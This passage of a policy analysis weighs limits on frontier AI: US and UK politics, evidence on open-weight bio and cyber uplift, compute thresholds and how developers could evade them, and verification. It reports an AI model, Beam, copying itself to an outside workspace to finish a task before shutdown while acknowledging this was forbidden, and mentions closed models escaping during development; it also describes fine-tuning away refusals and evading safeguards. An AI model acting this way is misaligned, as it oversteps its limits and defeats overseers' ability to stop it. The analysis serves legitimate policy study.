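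President Trump then tried to do much the same by executive order, telling the Justice Department in December 2025 to sue states whose AI laws his administration considered burdensome, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The White House also opposed a Republican-sponsored Utah bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That law concerns discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and healthcare, rather than catastrophic risk.

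Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, two days after Amodei proposed one. The following week he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that the term has a specific meaning. His speech is therefore good evidence that he opposes restraint, but weaker evidence that he wants the kind of system Sanders and Casar would ban. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reports.

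The federal government has used export controls to restrict some models and chips. But no federal law caps training compute or bars American developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Bills that would let officials block a release are still proposals.

### What the exit polls show

In the midterms of 3 November 2026, Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 65% of that group voted Democratic.

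NBC's poll did not measure whether the issue had changed anyone's vote, so this result does not show that people voted for limits on AI. By NBC's figures, 560 of every 1,000 voters called the issue crucial or major, and about 364 of those 560 voted Democratic. If all 364 would have voted Democratic anyway, the issue did not affect the result, but if 20 of them would otherwise have voted Republican, it improved the Democrats' margin by four percentage points, enough to decide a close race.

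Voters could also call several issues crucial. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that only 23 of the 56 percentage points came from people who chose "crucial", and that voters worried more about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. It describes the question as being about data centres alone, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the question also covered AI. In either case, voters could give the same answer because they were angry about electricity bills, feared extinction or wanted more data centres built. The question did not mention model weights or training compute.

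Other surveys point to a modest effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mainly voted Republican. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. This is better evidence than the exit poll, but it is still a correlation, and people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. When the researchers asked people to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

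### Races where AI was a central issue

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and was the candidate most closely identified with AI safety, lost a Democratic primary in New York in June. Micah Lasher beat him by 39% to 35% with most votes counted. But Lasher had always been the favourite, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He had the support of the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from AI companies, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

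Wiener won Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, where any Democrat would probably have won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a House seat in the state after making his record on AI regulation central to his campaign. That law addresses discrimination, so his victory is little evidence of support for limits on frontier models.

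Two candidates who wanted much stricter limits won in Michigan. William Lawrence, who called for a pause in developing advanced AI, won his House race, and Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat with a plan to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Both won in a very good year for Democrats, and Democrats with milder views on AI won too.

Data centres featured in bigger races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Abbott had once called Texas the future "epicenter of AI development", but during the year he said the state would stop issuing permits. Voters may not have believed him or may have had other reasons to replace him. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Wisconsin poll that found strong opposition to data centres, though respondents ranked the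 issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

The success rates of the two AI funding networks are also a poor guide to whether support has changed elections. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, according to NDTV Profit. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the winner of the Florida governor's race, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

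### What the new Congress can do

The election has changed how some politicians behave. Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill this year and plans another that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

Passing a law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill that every Democrat supported would also need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If all members voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A testing bill might get those votes, since Republicans have already sponsored several, but a pause that Trump calls a gift to China probably would not.

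Congress may act on electricity costs before it acts on AI itself. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. States may move faster on AI, because Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. But two Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York, refused to ban the release of dangerous models.

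### Britain's proposed compact

The British government is also starting with principles. Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but has not yet introduced it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

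Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

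The compact would be closer to SB 53 than to the ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support. None of its four announced subjects is a limit on weights or training compute, though independent checks could lead to one if governments agreed to block models that failed them. Much would depend on the United States, whose president had told the United Nations two months earlier that he would not rein in AI.

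## Whether limits on open weights fit the risk

Few laws limit the publication of model weights, and whether governments should pass more is a separate question. A limit is proportionate if it reduces the risk, no milder measure would do as well, and its benefits justify its drawbacks. All three conditions depend on marginal risk, the risk added by publishing the weights, because a limit cannot prevent harm that people could do just as easily with a search engine, a closed model or an open model they already have.

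### How to estimate marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. The table applies them to two threats.

| Step | Biological threat | Cyber threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify who might do what, and with which resources | Someone with little training tries to make a known virus | A criminal group tries to break into a company's network |
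| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Papers and websites already explain much of the science | Attackers already use automated tools to find flaws |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Laboratory work is hard to learn, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders | Companies look for flaws with similar tools and use several layers of protection |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | Do people get further with an open model than with the internet or a closed model? | Can an open model carry out attacks that existing tools cannot? |
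| 5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce the added risk | Could suppliers check more orders? | Could defenders use the same model to fix flaws first? |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Results for beginners may not hold for trained biologists | Defenders may be slow to install fixes |

Kapoor and colleagues judged seven early studies of misuse by these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though Kapoor and colleagues did not say they were wrong. In their own analysis, open models added little risk when attackers used them to find software flaws, since attackers had other tools and defenders could use the same models. Open models added more risk with fake sexual images, since people were already fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims, and many of these models could run on a phone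 or laptop.

The framework leaves out some of what worries campaigners most. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover as speculative. It also estimates only the risk of a release, so someone still has to weigh that risk against the benefits.

### Early claims about bioweapons

One of the incomplete studies, by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, found that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. But that information was already on the internet, and the study offered no evidence that the model added to the risk. The blogger 1a3orn similarly argued in the essay *Propaganda or Science* that the studies people cited on open models and bioterrorism lacked proper comparisons.

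This was a good criticism, but a study without a comparison leaves the size of the risk unknown rather than showing that it is small.

The first studies to compare people's performance with and without a language model found little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, in which the model made no significant difference. It also lists a later trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 raised participants' performance by a factor of 2.53. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that Anthropic's trials contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

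### What models add for beginners

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own study, in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

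Laboratory work produced a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models from mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

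So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI therefore seems to help beginners much more with analysis than with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with beginners may miss the people a model would help most. The review also reports that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA, so results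 from mid-2025 may understate the risk.

These trials tested closed models. The results are still relevant to open models, which reach similar abilities within months, but the trials did not measure how much risk publishing a model adds. That depends on how well closed models refuse harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that publishing an equally capable model would have added little risk. But the Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. As companies improve the safeguards on closed models, publishing a model with the same abilities adds more risk.

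### Worst-case tests of open models

A developer can estimate how much risk publishing a model's weights would add by attacking the model first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained the model further to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

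The altered model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on almost every biology test. It was generally the best open model at biology, but often only by a little, and the researchers probably overstated its lead because they had not given the other open models the same extra training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), company reviewers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which for biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI judged its own product, but its method was much better than testing only whether the released version refused harmful requests.

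Open models have improved since then. The American company Reflection AI published its model Beam in November 2026 and compared it with 12 other open models. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert.

The company also gave 20 people without a science education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. But one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

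Reflection AI concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives beginners material help, but the trial was too small to show this. If 2 of 10 people score above zero, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The trial also had no group with only the internet, so it compared the two models without measuring what either adds to a search engine. It does give some evidence that Beam was no more dangerous than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download.

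### Tests of hacking ability

The evidence on hacking has changed more clearly, because testers can measure how far a model gets in attacking a practice network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

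Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The practice network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so real companies would often be harder targets. On a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

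The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve them in early 2026. Kimi K3 became the first open model to do so, but it solved none of the company's hardest tasks, which involve finding flaws in real systems.

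Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open models added little cyber risk therefore no longer reflects what these models can do. The researchers also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Closed models still give defenders that advantage, but only if they carry out defenders' requests, which they did not do when Hugging Face's security team needed them in July.

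### How far open models trail and what a limit would gain

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks. It probably understated the open models' abilities slightly because it did not try to elicit their best performance. The estimate does not cover biology, where the lag could be different.

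Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on safeguards than on capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the frontier on capability but far behind on safety.

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model of similar strength. A law could extend that time by delaying publication, but only until someone outside its reach publishes a comparable model. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, an American company is ready to publish an open model with the same ability in May, and a Chinese company will publish one in July. An American ban would give defenders two more months, or no extra time if the Chinese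 company published in April instead.

The second case has been closer to the truth in 2026, because the open models that led these hacking tests were Chinese. An American law would have delayed Beam, but Beam came eighth of 13 on two tests of general biology, and it led the pathogen test by only 0.3 percentage points. A limit that China also adopted would achieve much more.

Even two extra months could be valuable for cyber defence. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. If the lag between closed and open models held, open models would match them between August and November. UK AISI warned that this could not be predicted from its results, and the open model Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. A few months would help less in biology, where new vaccines and laboratory controls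 can take years, unless governments used the time to adopt measures they had already prepared.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services can be controlled, and that publishing models like Kimi K3 undermines this approach. He also expects such models to bring wide benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

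### Whether milder measures would do as well

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising alternative for biology. Someone can easily remove a model's refusals, but would have to teach it knowledge it never learned. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety group Concordia AI, cites studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models made safer only after training, without performing worse on unrelated tasks.

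Filtering can also take little compute. Casper and colleagues describe a method that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, which would be under four hours of the 15-day training run in the earlier example. But the method also threw out many harmless documents, and a developer may discover a mistake only after finishing an expensive training run.

OpenAI's disappointing result with gpt-oss is weak evidence against filtering, because the company cut several sets of biology data by only about half, leaving plenty for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better when developers remove whole fields of science than when they remove narrow topics. Filtering cannot stop someone from giving the model the missing information later, for instance through a search tool. It also looks less promising for hacking than for biology.

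The main drawback of staged release is delay. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered the model as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. There is little direct evidence of how much harm staged release prevents, and the protection ends when the weights are published.

Worst-case testing costs more because a developer needs experts and enough computing power to imitate a serious attacker. A government can use the results to identify which models need a stricter limit, though testing alone does not make a model safer.

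Screening DNA orders deals with biological risk at a later stage. Suppliers check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous organism, regardless of which AI model the customer used or whether they used one at all. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from that year in support of compulsory screening and record-keeping. Suppliers and their customers would bear the costs, and AI users would lose nothing.

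AI could also weaken this defence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a test of getting round such screening. In Reflection AI's version of the test, the best open model earned less than half the available marks. That version involved no DNA orders, so it is unclear whether the attempts would have fooled a real supplier. Suppliers would still have to keep improving their checks, and compulsory screening reduces the need for limits on weights only while it works.

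### What restrictions would cost

Prices are one measure of what users would lose if they had to give up open models. UK AISI compared pairs of closed and open models on hacking tasks that both models in the pair could solve every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company that switched from the open model to the closed one could therefore pay about 2.5 to 45 times as much for the same work, though it might find a cheaper closed model.

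Limits on open weights would affect many people. By April 2026, Chinese labs accounted for more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different models, according to the Manhattan Institute. People had also built more than 150,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen. These figures measure use, and some users could easily switch to other models. Nobody has a comparable figure for the research or new products that a restriction would prevent.

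The size of these losses depends heavily on the kind of limit. A ban on downloading existing models would impose them at once and do little for safety, since criminals could keep their copies. A temporary hold on one unusually dangerous new model would leave every existing open model available, so users would lose only the new model's improvements while the hold lasted.

### Which limits fit which models

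The evidence favours stricter limits on a model only to the extent that it is more capable than the models people can already download. The comparison should use the model's abilities after testers have removed its safeguards.

| Model | Limits the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Clearly weaker than existing open models | Basic testing and documentation |
| About as capable as the best open models | Filtered training data, worst-case testing and staged release |
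| Well ahead of every open model, and able to give serious help with a weapon or major cyberattack | A hold on publishing the weights, with access through a monitored service |

The case for a hold is stronger if other countries adopt it, or if defenders have a definite use for the time. In biology, the evidence does not yet show that any open model has reached the bottom row, but the trials are too small and too focused on beginners to rule it out.

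Reflection AI mainly asks whether a release adds to the risk from models that are already open. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would instead base its scrutiny of a model on how it compares with the best closed models. It would set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and suspend the release of any model that crossed a "red line", such as posing a serious biological threat.

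Reflection AI's approach avoids pointless bans but lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Small increases in risk can also add up, a problem for which the framework cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If ten successive releases each made an attack 5% more likely, each would look nearly harmless, but together they would make an attack 63% more likely. According to the framework's summary, the report also holds that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, so it supports neither a general ban nor a general exemption.

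Specialists also disagree about whether open release makes people more likely to lose control of AI. The framework leaves this danger out because its developers see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Reflection AI did test for loss of control. In one scenario, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish the job. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed. The company rated the overall risk as limited, partly because Beam seemed to be trying to finish the task and showed no sign of trying to preserve itself.

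If a published model did this on a stranger's computer, its developer could not switch it off. But keeping weights private does not prevent a model from escaping during development, as OpenAI's closed models did in July. Limits on publication therefore fit the risk of misuse better than the risk of losing control, which can arise before a company decides whether to publish the model.

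## Whether limits on computing power fit the risk

A limit on training could reduce the risk of losing control of a model during development, which a limit on publishing model weights could not. But it will only work if training compute is a reasonable guide to how dangerous a model is and developers cannot easily reach the same ability in another way. The time it gains must also be worth what people give up.

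### Whether compute is a good measure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for counting the operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can't easily evade the measure, because using less compute with the same methods normally produces a weaker model. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies and universities.

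According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. Each connection is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a compute threshold mainly to identify models for officials to examine, and would base most later decisions on tests.

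Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds will probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. However, this example compares the models' sizes, not their training compute. A small model takes as much compute as a large one if its developer trains it on enough text. By the formula given earlier, Aya 23 would have matched BLOOM's training compute if it had been trained on 22 times as many tokens. Hooker also worked for an AI company, Cohere, which turned the essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

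Two OpenAI models are better evidence for Hooker's view. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, only about three times as many as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many models on a single scale of ability, where the gap between these two equals almost two years of average progress at the frontier. If the training estimate is right, GPT-5 also falls below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

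No one has shown that danger begins at a particular amount of training compute. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four name a level above which training would be illegal. MIRI's draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that moves each year to cover a set share of new models, and would combine compute with other measures. A moving threshold could keep a reporting rule up to date, but it would work badly for a ban because it would always prohibit some models, however safe they were.

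A crude measure does more harm in a ban than in a reporting rule. A reporting rule that covers a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time on tests, while a ban keeps everyone from having the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore opposes using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Supporters of a cap can answer that no better measure is available in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of, and testers also need a trained model. If a model could become dangerous during training, a rough measure that officials can apply beforehand may be better than a more accurate one they can only apply afterward.

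### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, the number of months until it has fallen tenfold is:

*h* × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 × *h*

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ after about 27 months, and a developer could then reach it without coming near a threshold of 10²⁶. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it was improving about threefold.

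Those figures may already be too low. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the recent speedup at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, though METR's estimate covers more than algorithms. If algorithms were improving twice as fast as before, in line with METR's central figure, the halving time would fall from eight months to four.

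*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, gives a much higher estimate, about 60-fold a year. The estimate is based on the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability. Developers of such models can copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so the figure may exaggerate how fast algorithms themselves improve. It also depends on the author's subjective weightings.

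| Factor by which the compute needed falls in a year | Halving time | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 8 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 20 months |
| 8 | 4 months | 13 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns against trusting the exact numbers. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold would become much less effective within one presidential term.

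Chips also get cheaper, with computation per dollar doubling every 2.1 years according to a figure cited by Heim and Koessler. If the computation needed for a given ability also halves every eight months, the cost of training a model to that ability would fall by about 95% in 27 months, and many more developers could afford it. Officials can respond by lowering the threshold, and the European Commission can do so without a new law, but each reduction brings smaller developers under the rules.

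A strict cap might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing power had not grown.

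But developers could still look for new methods under a cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Both findings could be right, because researchers may discover an idea on a small model with little computing power but need a large model to get its full benefit. For this reason, MIRI's treaty would restrict some research as well as training.

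### Ways round a limit on training

Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the European threshold, and then trains a second model on its answers. If the second model has 10 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, its training counts as 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the threshold, because the European Commission leaves out the parent's compute. The second model would probably be weaker than its parent but much stronger than its own training compute suggests. A law could also cover models trained on a regulated model's outputs, but officials would have to detect the distillation.

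Developers also use reinforcement learning after the main training. The model attempts problems, such as writing a program that passes certain tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Even a threshold that counted every operation would therefore barely reflect some large gains in ability. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving this stage out of the count, partly because developers repeat it often.

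A third method is to use more compute when the model answers, for example by having it produce many answers and select the best. Existing thresholds do not count this compute. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts.

Extra compute used to generate an answer eventually stops helping much. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model like GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute per answer. But counting this compute toward the legal threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

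Limits on chips or data centres restrict heavy use of AI models better than limits on training do. Thousands of copies of a model reasoning at length need many chips for as long as they run, so a cap on total computing power would restrict them even if no training run had crossed a threshold, provided companies could not build the same capacity elsewhere.

### Rules based on spending or ability

A rule based on company spending avoids disputes about which operations to count. The FRONTIER Act's July text, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for the biggest spenders. Spending counts whether it goes to training, experiments or answering customers, and auditors already check company accounts.

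A company's budget is a poor guide to how dangerous any one of its models is. A small company could distil a dangerous model without spending enough to be covered, while a rich company might be regulated for years without producing one. Rules based on company spending therefore work better for duties that apply to a whole company, such as protecting weights from theft, than for decisions about whether to allow a particular training run.

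A model's measured ability is more closely related to the danger people worry about than the computing power used to train it, but developers usually measure ability after training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that developers could apply earlier, based partly on perplexity. This measure is related to loss and falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

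In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the proposal but think companies could cheat. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would treat any text containing a Z as impossible. Auditors would easily notice this but might miss a subtler trick. Companies could also keep making their models more capable through reinforcement learning without breaking the limit.

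### Checking an international cap

Governments that agreed to a cap would want to know where each other's chips were and how they were being used. Because few companies make advanced chips, a register could track them from the factory, and inspectors could visit data centres to check that the chips were there.

Counting chips shows only the maximum amount of computing a data centre could do. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. The owner might have used those operations for a single training run or to answer queries from millions of customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need hardware records showing which chips worked together and for how long, and a way to stop the owner from falsifying those records.

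Some proposals would also cap a cluster's speed. One on Koopmanschap and Barten's list would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second as well as training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at the speed limit would need more than three years to reach the training limit, so inspectors would have plenty of time to find it. Hardware could also restrict how fast chips exchange data, which matters greatly in large training runs. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges, so developers could spread it over separate sites more easily.

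Most of this remains a proposal. No international cap exists, so inspectors have never had to check compliance with one. Export controls are not an encouraging precedent, because Moonshot may have evaded them. Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also suggest that a developer could evade a cap by splitting the work among sites too small to register.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors would also have to monitor more of the world's hardware to catch the same ability as chips and algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a model with that ability halves every eight months, training that takes 1,000 chips today could be done in the same time with 100 of the same chips 27 months from now. Fine-tuning would be especially easy to miss, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute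 of the main training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has modeled the effect of Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its median estimate is that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher.

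The estimate is so low mainly because it assumes Anthropic's research continues. While the main training run is on hold, researchers can improve existing models and look for better methods for the company to use when training begins in January. The forecast also depends on how soon AI can take over AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers by extrapolating the trend in how much it speeds up their work, but this trend may not continue.

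The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown and has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A low estimate for a voluntary delay helps its case for stronger measures. Its basic reasoning is still convincing, because a company that keeps doing research can make up much of the lost time.

Anthropic's delay may have benefits that the forecast does not measure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. If better security prevents someone from stealing a powerful model, the delay might be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

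Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But it accepts that the company probably moved something, since Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

If one company delays, a rival may still build the first dangerous model on the original schedule. A delay by every developer would prevent that. But if they all continued their research during the delay, each might make up most of the lost time, and the whole industry might be delayed by only a few days.

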